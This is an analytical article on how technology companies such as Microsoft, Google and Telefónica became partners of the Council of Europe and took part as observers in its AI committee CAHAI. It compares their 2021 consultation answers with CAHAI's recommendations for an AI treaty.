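# Technology companies in the Council of Europe's AI committee (CAHAI) and its Digital Partnership

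## How technology companies gained access to the Council of Europe, 2016 to 2020

The Council of Europe is an organisation of European governments that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was founded in 1949, is based in Strasbourg, and had 47 member states until it excluded Russia in 2022. It is separate from the EU, although every EU country is a member. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers.

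The organisation produces two main kinds of text, conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, which can include states outside Europe. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime had 64 parties by the end of 2019, according to the final report on the organisation's internet strategy (Council of Europe, 2019). A recommendation from the Committee of Ministers carries political weight but no legal force. Specialised committees draft both kinds of text, so anyone who cares about the wording has a reason to want to attend their meetings.

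On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers created the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). Under its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), it had until the end of 2021 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what one might contain. The terms also admitted "partner internet companies" to meetings as observers, who may attend and speak but not vote. These companies had become partners through an arrangement that the Council began in 2017 to address other problems.

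### From a strategy to signed letters

The Digital Partnership, as it is now called, goes back to the Internet Governance Strategy that the Committee of Ministers adopted on 30 March 2016. In it, the ministers called for more dialogue with internet companies because they considered the companies critical to dealing with online extremism, abuse and crime. They planned a "platform" where governments and companies would meet, which at first had a fairly specific purpose. EuroDIG's *Council of Europe platform between governments and major Internet companies* (2016), the programme page for a side event that June, gives two examples of its intended work: model terms of service for online platforms, and principles of accountability and transparency for how companies handle personal data.

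In November 2016 the Council held an informal brainstorming session in Paris, which the Council of Europe (2016) described as a call to internet companies to work together on shared values. Participants discussed hate speech, terrorism, cybercrime and child protection, as well as what companies stood to gain and what they wanted from governments. The invitation seems to have come from the Council, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a signatory, agrees on this point in *Council of Europe establishes cooperation with DIGITAL SME for human rights*. Companies may have lobbied for the invitation beforehand, though there is no evidence of this in either account.

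Thorbjørn Jagland, then Secretary General, signed the first letters on 8 November 2017. The Council of Europe (2017) named eight companies: Apple, Deutsche Telekom, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Kaspersky Lab, Orange and Telefónica. The six associations were:

- the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade body
- DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital technology industry in Brussels
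- the European Digital SME Alliance, for small and medium-sized firms
- the European Telecommunications Network Operators' Association (ETNO)
- GSMA, which represents mobile operators worldwide
- the Global Network Initiative (GNI), in which companies, non-profit organisations and universities work against censorship and for privacy

Jagland said in his speech at the signing, which the Council of Europe published as *Ceremonial Signature*, that the organisation was giving the private sector a "formal, institutional role" for the first time, and that others could join later. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, and EuroISPA, a federation of internet providers' associations, joined in May 2018.

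Nine more partners joined in 2020. Five had exchanged letters by 6 February: the Canadian AI company Element AI, the chip maker Intel, the engineers' association IEEE, the internet address registry RIPE NCC, and ICCO, which represents public relations consultancies. AT&T signed in April, and BT, IBM and the Internet Society signed in November.

### The 25 partners

In its June 2021 overview, the Council of Europe (2021) counted 25 partners, including 14 companies, seven associations of companies and three professional associations. These groups add up to 24, and the remaining partner is presumably GNI, which fits none of them.

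Thirteen of the 25 partners came from the United States. Nine of these were companies: Apple, AT&T, Cloudflare, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and ServiceNow. ServiceNow got its place by buying Element AI in 2020, which gave the American partners their majority. The other five companies were Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based cybersecurity firm, and four European telecommunications operators (BT, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica). After the sale of Element AI, the partnership had no company from outside the United States whose main business was AI.

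Four of the associations had their offices in Belgium, which the Council attributed to the EU institutions being nearby. Associations also complicate the count, because a company could be present more than once. BT, for example, was itself a partner, belonged to GNI, and was active in both ETNO and GSMA.

### The terms of the letters

The letters share a standard annex of ten short paragraphs. Its stated purpose is to strengthen dialogue and to "explore ways to respect" the rights of internet users in line with the Council's conventions and standards. This is a much weaker commitment than a promise to respect those rights. The parties also agree to exchange information and good practice, and each names a liaison.

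Partners may use the Council's official logo to publicise the cooperation if they follow the Council's design guidelines, but need further agreement for any other use. The two sides assess the arrangement together "at regular intervals", with no set timetable or criteria and no duty to publish the result. Under paragraph 9, nothing in the exchange of letters obliges either side to take part in, contribute to or support the other's activities. A company that signs can therefore still oppose a treaty the Council is drafting, and the Council is free to act against the company's advice.

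The annex does not require a human rights audit or impact assessment, and it does not oblige partners to disclose their lobbying or publish what they submit to committees. It has no admission test and no procedure for suspending a partner. It also leaves out the model terms of service and accountability principles of 2016. The annex is about the internet and does not mention AI.

The sentence that applies the Council's ordinary committee rules to companies, with the necessary adaptations, probably has the most practical effect. Under these rules, set out in the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2011)24 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2011), observers have no vote and pay their own expenses. The committee can vote on an observer's proposal only if a member sponsors it. Meetings are closed to the public.

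Observer status gives companies a stronger position than their lack of a vote suggests. The secretariat sends working documents to observers as well as members at least 20 days before a meeting, so a company has time to study a draft and prepare a response. Ad hoc committees such as CAHAI also do not decide matters of substance by voting. They look for a unanimous recommendation and, if that fails, make a majority one and record the dissent. Lacking a vote therefore matters less, and persuading a single government can matter a lot. Because the meetings are closed, outsiders cannot easily check what a company said in them.

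### What each side gets

The Council has been quite open about what it offers. In a background note on the letters, the Council of Europe wrote that they give companies a "recognized status" and let them sit beside governments in the shaping of internet policy. A later leaflet in which the Council of Europe advertises the partnership has a fuller list of benefits. Companies can:

- raise public trust by showing their commitment to human rights
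- learn about the Council's legal frameworks
- reach its member and observer states and civil society groups, a network that doubles as an "early warning system" for legal trouble
- find out what governments expect, especially in countries where they have no office yet
- inform the Council's digital policies, so that regulation is "realistic"
- run their social responsibility programmes more effectively

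Descriptions of the policy benefit to companies have varied. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe expands cooperation with internet companies*, a news note on the five partners of February 2020, includes "influence over the development of Internet policies" in its quoted list of benefits. In the leaflet, companies "inform" policy, and on the Council of Europe's current partnership page they "contribute" to it. "Influence" may be Digital Watch's paraphrase, so the change of verb shows little. Each version offers companies much the same thing, a chance to comment on rules that may later apply to them.

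The Council of Europe wanted expertise and cooperation from the companies. In its 2019 report, it credited the dialogue with a better grasp of complex technical matters and wider promotion of its standards. Its cybercrime work also depends on companies that hold the evidence. In September 2020, Facebook and Cloudflare took part in a webinar on how investigators can work with multinational service providers.

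The two sets of interests can conflict. In February 2019 a working group began to draft guidelines for partnerships between schools and private companies. Google is the only company the Council of Europe lists at that first meeting, which was to agree on the principles and main topics. Two associations of network operators and one of small firms joined the second meeting. Google knew the field, but it also had an obvious stake in how strict the guidelines would be.

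### How AI entered the arrangement

The Council of Europe took up AI, which was not in its 2016 strategy, through a committee of experts on automated data processing (MSI-AUT). In 2018 and 2019 the committee worked on several texts, chiefly a recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. Its 13 members were mostly academics and officials. Two came from the digital rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, and none came from a technology company, though companies took part as non-members.

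The Council of Europe's *Participants* (2018) lists Google, Deutsche Telekom and EuroISPA at the first meeting, in March 2018. Google and Microsoft attended the second, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2018). Microsoft was the only company at the third, in March 2019, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2019). For the last meeting, in September 2019, the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2019) lists two people from Microsoft and one from Google. The Council left the Google representative out of its overview of partner activities. The lists mark absent members as "apologised" but put no such mark beside a company's name, so they are decent evidence that the companies attended. Judging by the job titles, the companies sent policy staff and lawyers, which is a little odd given the hope of learning technical matters from them.

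It is much harder to tell whether these people changed the text. At the second meeting, "members and participants" together took the view that the recommendation should be "innovation-neutral". The committee also agreed that its text on the responsibilities of business would draw on experience with voluntary commitments and self-regulation, meaning rules that companies set for themselves. Companies would have liked both points, but the report attributes neither to anyone by name, and many academics and governments hold the same views.

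A public consultation on the draft drew more than 50 sets of comments, including a joint set from the digital rights group Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation. The committee then went through the draft line by line at its final meeting. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* (2019) welcomed the result "with great enthusiasm" and urged governments to adopt it, so the group very probably did not think that Google and Microsoft had seriously weakened the text. The Council published the recommendation on 8 April 2020, as noted in TU Delft's *Council of Europe Recommendations on Human Rights Impacts of Algorithmic Systems* (2020).

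Meanwhile, ministers had taken up the question. On 26 and 27 February 2019, the Council of Europe and the Finnish government held a conference in Helsinki. *Governing the Game Changer* (Council of Europe, 2019) contains the programme and conclusions. John Frank, a Microsoft vice president, opened an exhibition where developers and others presented their work. The chairman of eco, an internet industry association, sat on the human rights panel, and a director from IEEE sat on the rule of law panel. Google, Facebook, Orange, Telefónica and GNI attended.

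Industry was visible in Helsinki, but the discussion did not favour self-regulation. Speakers who raised soft law and ethics were "highly sceptical" of using them in place of binding law, though many thought them a useful complement. The milder formal conclusions include ethical guidelines and self-regulation as "additional tools", leave the Council to assess whether further measures are necessary, and do not call for a treaty.

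On 17 May 2019, in Helsinki, the Committee of Ministers told its deputies to examine the feasibility of a legal framework for AI (Council of Europe, 2019). In June, representatives of the partners met the Committee of Ministers in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe lists the feasibility of such a framework among the topics discussed across this meeting and an earlier one in May 2018, and the timing suggests that it came up in June. If so, partners were discussing the project with governments about three months before CAHAI existed.

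CAHAI's terms of reference then made a signed letter more valuable by listing partner companies as observers. A company could get a place on the committee as an observer by signing an annex with hardly any obligations in it. Human rights organisations and other civil society groups, universities, and companies outside the partnership had to seek admission under the general rules, which normally require a unanimous decision by the committee.

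In March 2020 the Council of Europe (2020) wrote that its broader digital work, for example through CAHAI, "has attracted new companies". The dates are consistent with this, since no partners joined between May 2018 and CAHAI's creation, and then nine joined in a single year. The Council's records show IEEE at CAHAI's first meeting, in November 2019, before it became a partner. Interest in AI could easily explain why Element AI, Intel and IBM joined too, but it less obviously explains why a registry of internet addresses or an association of public relations firms did. The Council was also recruiting, because it wanted start-ups, engineers' associations and standard-setting bodies in the debate alongside the large internet and telecommunications companies it already had.

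## Which companies took part in CAHAI, 2019 to 2021

CAHAI took its decisions in a plenary, where each of the 47 member states could send a delegation. The plenary met six times between November 2019 and December 2021. Three working groups prepared most of what it discussed:

- The Policy Development Group wrote a feasibility study in 2020. It then worked on a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and on guidance for the public sector.
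- The Consultations and Outreach Group proposed whom CAHAI should consult and how.
- The Legal Frameworks Group, which first met in February 2021, looked for elements that a treaty might contain.

A secretariat of Council of Europe staff wrote the meeting reports and some of the drafts. The co-chairs of the Legal Frameworks Group, Valcke and Villa (2021), explain in *Progress Report* that seven subgroups first worked on topics such as transparency, discrimination and "red lines" for AI. The full group debated their results, and the secretariat turned the work of five subgroups into model provisions, which stayed confidential. A text had therefore been discussed several times before it reached the plenary, and anyone who wanted to change the wording probably had a better chance in a subgroup.

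### What partners could do without a vote

CAHAI's terms of reference and the membership lists of two of its working groups class the partner companies as observers. In the June 2022 version of the annex to its letters, the Council of Europe (2022) instead calls companies "participants", a separate category in its committee rules. The label seems to have made little practical difference, since only member states could vote.

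Observers could speak in the plenary, comment on drafts, join working groups and help write texts. The Consultations and Outreach Group was open to participants and observers who expressed interest and would contribute "professionally and continuously", according to the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Consultations and Outreach Group (CAHAI-COG)* (2020). The Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis (2020) reported that, as an observer, it was helping to draft three chapters of the feasibility study, including the one on the main features of a legal framework. A company in the same group could presumably have done this too.

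Observers had no say in who else was admitted. CAHAI heard applicants for observer status in closed session, with only the heads of national delegations present.

### 129 places on paper

In a factsheet of April 2021, the Council of Europe's *Composition of the CAHAI* (2021), the organisation counted 129 "representatives" and called this composition "highly representative of the diversity of AI stakeholders". The total is really a count of member states and organisations:

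| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Member states | 47 |
| Observer states | 6 |
| Council of Europe bodies | 24 |
| Other international organisations | 9 |
| Partner internet companies | 26 |
| Human rights, civil society and academic organisations | 17 |

The company figure is one too high because ETNO, the association of telecommunications operators, is listed twice under slightly different names. Correcting this leaves the 25 partners, not all of which are businesses. The civil society group of 17 includes the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business worldwide. Moving it to the company group leaves 16 civil society organisations.

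The factsheet also slightly undercounts civil society. It counts the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, as one of the 24 Council bodies. CAHAI had admitted several more organisations by the end of 2021, making the two groups almost equal in size.

### Who came to the plenaries

A company's listing on the factsheet is poor evidence that it attended. Two kinds of record are better evidence. The first is a workplan in which the Council of Europe logged companies' involvement in its activities from 2018 to 2021. The second is CAHAI's own lists of participants. The list for the first plenary is the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019). Those for the fourth and fifth are annexed to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021) and *Rapport de réunion abrégé et liste des décisions* (2021), respectively,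 and the list for the sixth is a separate document (Council of Europe, 2021).

| Plenary | Partners in the workplan | Partners in the list of participants | Civil society, professional and academic observers in the same list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, November 2019 | ETNO, GSMA, IEEE, Microsoft | ETNO, GSMA, Microsoft | 1 |
| 2nd, July 2020 | European Digital SME Alliance, GSMA, IEEE, Microsoft | – | – |
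| 3rd, December 2020 | IEEE, Microsoft | – | – |
| 4th, February 2021 | ETNO, IEEE, Microsoft | AT&T, ETNO, Facebook, IBM, IEEE, Microsoft, RIPE NCC, Telefónica | 7 |
| 5th, July 2021 | IEEE | European Digital SME Alliance, IBM, Microsoft, Telefónica (IEEE as guest speaker) | 8 |
| 6th, November to December 2021 | – | IBM, Telefónica | 11 |

The last column leaves out organisations whose applications were still pending, which is why it is so low for the first meeting. The entries for the second and third plenaries come only from the workplan and may well be incomplete.

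Facebook sent two people to the fourth plenary, and IBM's government affairs executive is on the lists for the fourth, fifth and sixth. Telefónica came to the same three meetings as IBM. The workplan misses all of this attendance, and it shows no plenary attendance by Google or Apple either.

It may also list companies that did not attend. For a cybercrime conference in November 2021, it names every partner as a participant, including Element AI under its old name, which looks more like a mailing list than a record of who came. CAHAI's lists are more reliable because they give names and job titles and leave a blank beside absent organisations. They could still include people who registered for an online meeting but never joined.

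IEEE, which was not yet a partner, appears in the workplan at the first plenary but not in the list. The list's heading for civil society and other private bodies is empty and marked "pending decision", so IEEE may have attended without a recognised status.

Together, the two records list ten of the 25 partners at one or more plenaries. Only five of the ten were individual companies: AT&T, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Telefónica. Microsoft was the most regular, and at least one record lists it at each of the first five meetings. Neither record lists Google or Apple at any plenary. Google's absence is surprising, because it had taken part in the earlier expert committee on algorithms. One guess is that Google cared more about the EU's own AI law, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021.

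### Who joined the working groups

The working groups' membership lists from June 2021 differ from the plenary records. *Progress Report* (Teves and Turbek, 2021) names Facebook, Telefónica, IEEE and ICCO, the association of public relations consultancies, as the partners in the Policy Development Group. For the Legal Frameworks Group, Valcke and Villa list Telefónica, IEEE, ICCO and RIPE NCC, the internet address registry. Microsoft was in neither group, though it had taken part in the plenary. ICCO was in both, though it does not appear in either plenary record.

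Alongside its four partners, each group had eight observers from civil society, the professions and academia. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Homo Digitalis, which campaign on digital rights, belonged to both groups. About 20 member states also had seats in each.

According to these membership lists, Telefónica, IEEE and ICCO had the widest formal access of any partners, with places in both drafting groups as well as the plenary. The lists do not show who attended or spoke.

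The Consultations and Outreach Group had 13 national representatives and ten participants and observers, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Progress Report* (2020). Andrey Neznamov, one of its two co-chairs, represented Russia. He was a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences and also Sberbank's executive director for AI regulation. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and helped prepare the country's national AI strategy. It did not become a partner until 2021.

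This position was more important than any that a partner held through its letter. The group drew up a map of organisations to consult and marked some as "top priority". A representative of the Conference of INGOs coordinated the mapping with Neznamov's support. The group also needed the plenary's approval. In July 2021 Neznamov presented the results of CAHAI's public consultation to the plenary.

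Two other delegations included employees of telecommunications companies outside the partnership. The Czech delegation at the fourth plenary included a communications manager at Vodafone's Czech business, who also sat on the Czech government's human rights council. Turkey's delegation at the sixth included a legal coordinator from the mobile operator Turkcell. There is no sign that either spoke for an employer. But a company employee in a national delegation is much closer to a vote than an observer is, and counting only partners leaves such people out.

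### The feasibility study

The plenary adopted the feasibility study in December 2020 after an online meeting of more than 200 people, as the Council of Europe reported in *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*. The law journal MediaLaws, itself an observer, summarised the outcome as a recommendation that the Committee of Ministers ask CAHAI to work out the elements of a framework, which could include a binding instrument alongside non-binding ones.

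Casper Klynge, Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs and formerly Denmark's tech ambassador, gave opening remarks at that meeting, along with the Council of Europe's Secretary General, the president of its Parliamentary Assembly and a German state secretary. According to the Council's meeting report, Klynge "emphasised the need for a legal framework" and spoke of observers' part in working towards an international convention. No civil society organisation gave opening remarks, although the Dutch organisation ALLAI had spoken at CAHAI's first meeting, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller opens first meeting of CAHAI at the Council of Europe*.

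Klynge's remarks were general, and the detailed debate was mostly between governments. The Netherlands, Russia, Sweden and Israel wanted a conclusion that did not favour one type of instrument. The Netherlands added that hard law was not necessarily the best answer, while Germany argued for a new instrument specific to AI. Russia wanted to drop the study's "red" and "green" lines, meaning problematic and positive uses of AI, and assess risks in each context instead.

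Comments from several observers are also on record. Access Now raised transparency and accountability. The International Bar Association commented on due diligence and AlgorithmWatch on the responsibility of public authorities, and the committee then changed the chapter on the main elements of a framework.

The secretariat attributed nothing to a company in its account of the debate on the first seven chapters. Companies may have commented in writing or persuaded a government beforehand. But the open resistance to committing to binding law came from states, and Microsoft's public position was more favourable to a convention than that of several governments.

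### Talks, side events and conferences

Companies and associations also took part outside CAHAI's formal business. At the fifth plenary, IEEE had an hour on the agenda for 7 July 2021. Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran its standards association, gave a talk on defending democracy and the rule of law in the age of AI and joined a discussion afterwards. The talk could not have affected the committee's list of decisions, which it had adopted that morning.

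Sony, which was not a partner, took part in side events at the second and fifth plenaries. The event at the fifth was on human rights and service robots. In January 2021 Microsoft took part in a conference on human rights and AI under Germany's presidency of the Committee of Ministers, but the workplan does not specify whether it had a speaker. That May, under the Hungarian presidency, senior people from Microsoft, the European Digital SME Alliance and Twitter spoke at a conference on AI regulation. Twitter was not a partner either, so companies evidently did not have to be partners to take part in these events.

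### Was access unequal?

CAHAI's rules arguably favoured companies. This is an inference from the rules and lists, not from a published complaint about the committee. Partners got their places as a group through their letters, and could advertise the cooperation even if they never attended. Each civil society organisation needed a hearing and a unanimous decision. As of April 2021, companies and their associations also outnumbered civil society organisations on paper.

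In February 2021 CAHAI admitted two organisations but could not reach the required unanimity on another, the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, and it referred that application to the Committee of Ministers. The Council of Europe did not record who objected or why. By July the centre was listed with the admitted organisations, which suggests that it eventually got in. CAHAI approved all five applicants that month, including Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies.

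In practice the imbalance in numbers mostly disappeared. Civil society, professional and academic observers outnumbered partners by two to one in both drafting groups and by 11 to 2 at the last plenary, though only member states could vote. The observers' views also reached the text. Homo Digitalis told the December 2020 plenary that it was very satisfied with how inclusively the committee had drafted the chapter on legal options.

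That addresses the concern about numbers better than the concern about access. Google and Apple could have followed the drafts without attending any meetings, because observers were entitled to the working documents either way. A company could then take its objections to a friendly government. A small digital rights group could do the same, but it would usually have fewer staff and fewer contacts in national governments.

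## What companies told CAHAI in 2021, and what it recommended

CAHAI's meeting reports include very little of what companies said. A questionnaire that the committee ran from 30 March to 9 May 2021 is better evidence, because the Council of Europe published the full answers and named the organisations that sent them.

### The consultation

The questionnaire was for institutions, not individuals, and had 50 numbered questions, most of them multiple choice or statements to agree or disagree with. On its web page for the exercise, *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*, the Council of Europe promised to pass the results, as a "non-binding support tool", to the Legal Frameworks Group, which was drafting the elements of a treaty.

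The secretariat analysed the answers with an outside expert, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, and CAHAI's Consultations and Outreach Group reviewed the result. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) counts 260 responses. Civil society sent 30.8% of them, government bodies 28.1%, academia 20.4%, private business 19.2% (about 50 responses) and the internet technical community 1.5%.

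The totals cover only the institutions that chose to answer, so they are not a representative poll. Each reply counted equally, so the Greek municipality of Thebes had the same weight as Microsoft. Huawei has two entries because two of its companies replied.

### Which partners answered

Only two of the 25 partners, Microsoft and IEEE's standards body, seem to have replied under their own names. Both replies are in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (F to M)* (2021), which has none from Facebook, Google, IBM or Intel. *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (A to E)* (2021) has none from Apple, AT&T, BT, Cloudflare or Deutsche Telekom. *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (N to Z)* (2021) has none from Orange, ServiceNow or Telefónica, but it includes one from Sberbank, which became a partner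 later that year.

A missing reply is weak evidence that a company had no view. Telefónica sat in both groups drafting CAHAI's recommendations, so it had a better way to comment than a questionnaire. Other partners may have commented through an association. For instance, the American Chamber of Commerce in Turkey replied, and its members could well include some of the American partners.

Microsoft dated its reply 12 May and IEEE 11 May, both after the closing date. This doesn't appear to be special treatment, because the Council also published the answers of a government centre in Azerbaijan that replied on 7 July, with a note that they came too late for the analysis. The two partners' entries have no such note, so the secretariat presumably included them in the analysis.

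### What Microsoft wanted

Microsoft chose binding law for AI systems that pose high risks with a high probability. It also "rather disagreed" that self-regulation is sufficient and that it is more efficient than government regulation.

Microsoft's support for binding law had limits. The questionnaire also asked about low risks with a high probability and high risks with a low probability. For both, Microsoft chose "none of the above" over a ban, a moratorium, binding law or self-regulation. It had no opinion on which sectors need a binding instrument.

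In its written answers, Microsoft argued that risk depends on how someone uses a system, and that developers should identify risks, reduce them and test the system before anyone uses it. It said nobody should use a system if its developers cannot reduce the risks. When the questionnaire asked about systems "proven to violate human rights", Microsoft wanted to prohibit only the use that causes the violation. The distinction matters to a company that sells general-purpose tools, because a ban on one use leaves the product on the market.

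Microsoft was cooler about specific duties. It rather disagreed that:

- public authorities should always have access to the code behind AI systems for external audits
- people should always be told when they are interacting with an AI system
- people should have a right to demand that a human review an algorithmic decision
- governments should prohibit facial recognition in public spaces

It also opposed a specific liability regime for AI, and had no opinion on whether states should set up public oversight mechanisms. But it fully agreed that a human judge should review any AI decision in court proceedings. It rather agreed that people should get a meaningful explanation of algorithmic decisions, and that the authorities must be told about flaws that could violate human rights.

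The questionnaire listed five ways to check compliance and asked which belonged in a binding instrument. Microsoft picked one, an assessment of a system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It wanted certification, audits and automated monitoring to be non-binding. It had no opinion on the status of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. A company can usually carry out an impact assessment itself, while audits and access to code let outsiders check its work. Microsoft's answers therefore fit a law that requires companies to assess their own systems but leaves most outside checks voluntary.

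### How four others answered

The table compares Microsoft with IEEE, Sberbank, the Belgium-based Huawei EU and the French IT company Atos. Neither Huawei nor Atos was a partner. "Agree" and "disagree" each include both mild and strong answers.

| Question | Microsoft | IEEE | Huawei EU | Atos | Sberbank | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proven to violate human rights | Prohibit that use | Allow if certified | Ban temporarily | Regulate heavily | No opinion | 55% ban |
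| High risk, high probability | Binding law | Binding law | Moratorium | Moratorium | Binding law | 52% binding law |
| Low risk, high probability | None of the above | Binding law | Self-regulation | Self-regulation | Self-regulation | 58% binding law |
| Self-regulation is more efficient | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Agree | 75.5% disagree |
| Self-regulation is sufficient | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | 85% disagree |
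| Authorities should have access to code | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | 82% agree |
| Prohibit facial recognition in public | Disagree | Disagree | No opinion | Disagree | Disagree | 53% agree |
| Specific liability regime | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 60% yes |
| Impact assessments | Binding | Binding | Non-binding | Binding | Non-binding | 79% binding |
| Audits | Non-binding | Binding | Binding | Non-binding | Non-binding | 69% binding |

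None of the five thought self-regulation was enough, and none wanted to prohibit facial recognition in public spaces. They agreed on little else and differed even on how to define AI. Microsoft and Sberbank each wrote their own definition, Huawei wanted a simple and technology-neutral one, and IEEE preferred to focus on automated decision-making. Atos wanted no definition because it expected any fixed wording to become too limiting.

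IEEE, the only one of the five that is not a company, favoured regulation the most. It chose binding law at all three risk levels and wanted those who buy and operate AI to be liable, as well as those who build it. It also asked repeatedly for independent standards and certification, from which it would probably benefit as a standards body.

Huawei thought self-regulation was more efficient than government regulation but not sufficient. It suggested a European fund to compensate people harmed by AI systems. It also proposed an international governance body modelled on 3GPP, the telecommunications industry partnership that sets standards for mobile networks. Atos wanted penalties like those for breaches of data privacy.

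Sberbank was furthest from the majority. It rather agreed that existing instruments were sufficient, completely disagreed with giving authorities access to code, and called audits "not useful". It also wanted mechanisms that would let states deal with AI "without external interference". It named deepfakes as the greatest risk, but said it had picked them at random because the questionnaire did not fit its view that any application can be safe or harmful.

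Sberbank executive Andrey Neznamov co-chaired the group that reviewed the analysis. This was nominally a conflict of interest, but there is no sign that it affected the results, which went heavily against Sberbank's answers.

For comparison, the digital rights group Homo Digitalis fully agreed with access to code and with banning facial recognition in public. It wanted a binding instrument to include all five compliance mechanisms, and developers and deployers to bear the burden of proof when someone claims harm.

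### What the totals say about business

The secretariat did not break its percentages down by type of respondent. In the Council of Europe analysis, the phrase "stakeholders in the different sectors, 75,5% and 85% respectively" gives the overall results for the two questions on self-regulation, although it could be read as giving figures for two sectors.

The totals therefore cannot show what businesses as a whole thought, but they do limit how many could have held each view. Only 16 respondents agreed that self-regulation is sufficient, so even if all of them were businesses, they would make up less than a third of the roughly 50 business replies. But 31 respondents agreed that self-regulation is more efficient, so most businesses could have held that view.

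"Business" was also a broad category. It included Ifori, a Belgian firm that thought the biggest issue was the concentration of media, data, AI and finance in a few hands, a view many digital rights groups would share.

The secretariat compared the sectors on surveillance. Civil society organisations used the word "surveillance" almost 200 times, the public sector just under 20 times and the private sector barely ten. Civil society sent more replies, but even per reply it used the word about twelve times as often as business did. The secretariat saw a "wide gap" between civil society's expectations of the legal framework and those of the other two sectors.

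The secretariat also concluded that 74% of respondents across all sectors supported a legally binding instrument. However, 74% is the share who disagreed that existing instruments, binding or not, are sufficient to regulate AI, and someone could hold that view and want only better guidance. The questions on risk levels are a sounder basis for the conclusion, and in those, support for binding law ranged from 52% to 61%.

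At least one civil society group criticised the consultation. The association save space e.V. complained in its reply that nobody had consulted Romani communities directly and that Romani organisations had no structural funding to form a position or lobby. The reply seems to confuse the Council of Europe with the EU, but its complaint about resources holds either way, and companies such as Microsoft and Huawei are unlikely to have the same problem.

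### What CAHAI recommended

CAHAI adopted its recommendations unanimously at its last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), the committee called for a "legally binding transversal instrument", meaning a single treaty that would apply across sectors. More detailed texts for particular sectors could follow, whether binding or not.

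CAHAI recommended that the treaty cover both public and private actors, and repeated this in its passages on the treaty's purpose, scope and fundamental principles. It also wanted states to consider the role of online platforms, since the concentration of economic power and data could undermine democracy. How the treaty should treat private companies later became a major dispute in the negotiations.

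Obligations would depend on risk, with categories such as low, high and unacceptable. For unacceptable risks, the treaty should allow a full or partial ban or moratorium, but only if there was objective evidence of the risk and no other feasible measure would be as effective. States should be able to lift a ban once someone had found a way to reduce the risk. CAHAI drew particular attention to some systems that use biometrics to identify or categorise people, especially where they lead to mass surveillance, and to social scoring used to decide who gets essential services.

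CAHAI wanted a model for assessing AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it called HUDERIA. It thought the model should be non-binding and did not need to be part of the treaty. Every system would get an initial review, but a full assessment should be mandatory only where there were clear signs of risk.

CAHAI also recommended independent supervisory authorities, protection for whistle-blowers and a provision encouraging regulatory sandboxes. It said people should have a right to know when AI helps to decide something that affects their legal rights, and a right to an effective remedy in those cases. It suggested only a closer look at civil liability.

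### Where the recommendations match the companies' answers

The passage on bans matches Microsoft's position most closely. Both CAHAI and Microsoft wanted to try reducing a risk first and to prohibit something only if that failed. But according to the secretariat's analysis, a government made a similar proposal, which was to press developers to fix a flawed system before banning it. The drafters could have taken the approach from Microsoft, from that government, or from neither.

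CAHAI also stopped short of recommending a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, which suited at least four of the five organisations in the table. Respondents to the consultation were divided, with 53% in favour of a ban and 25% against. Because CAHAI looked for unanimity, it would probably have avoided recommending one anyway, particularly as police forces are among the main users of the technology.

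Company influence is more plausible on access to code. Microsoft, Atos and Sberbank opposed such access, while 82% of respondents supported it. CAHAI recommended only that systems be auditable and did not mention code. However, CAHAI had decided to leave detailed technical parameters out of the treaty, which could explain the omission.

On other points CAHAI went against Microsoft or gave it only part of what it wanted:

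- **Impact assessment:** Microsoft, IEEE and Atos wanted it in a binding instrument, as did 79% of all respondents. CAHAI's non-binding model was closer to the answers of Huawei and Sberbank, neither of which was a partner at the time.
- **Telling people about AI:** Microsoft opposed a duty to do so in all circumstances. CAHAI recommended a right to know, with exceptions, for systems that help to decide people's rights or other significant interests.
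- **Human review:** Microsoft opposed a general right to it. CAHAI made it mandatory only for the public sector, though it also proposed a wider right to choose contact with a human.
- **Liability:** Microsoft said no to a special regime and 60% of respondents said yes. CAHAI put off the decision.

CAHAI's main recommendation, a binding treaty that covers companies, is hard to attribute to any of them. Microsoft supported binding law for the most serious risks, but so did most respondents, and Germany had argued for a new instrument in 2020. The questionnaire had no question on whether a treaty should apply to private companies, so there are no direct answers to compare with the recommendation. Companies did not invent the risk categories either. The European Commission used them in its April 2021 proposal for an EU law, and CAHAI wanted its treaty to be consistent with EU rules.

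All five organisations in the table called regulatory sandboxes useful, and CAHAI recommended them. But CAHAI did not get the idea from the consultation, because sandboxes were already in the feasibility study it had adopted months before the consultation opened.

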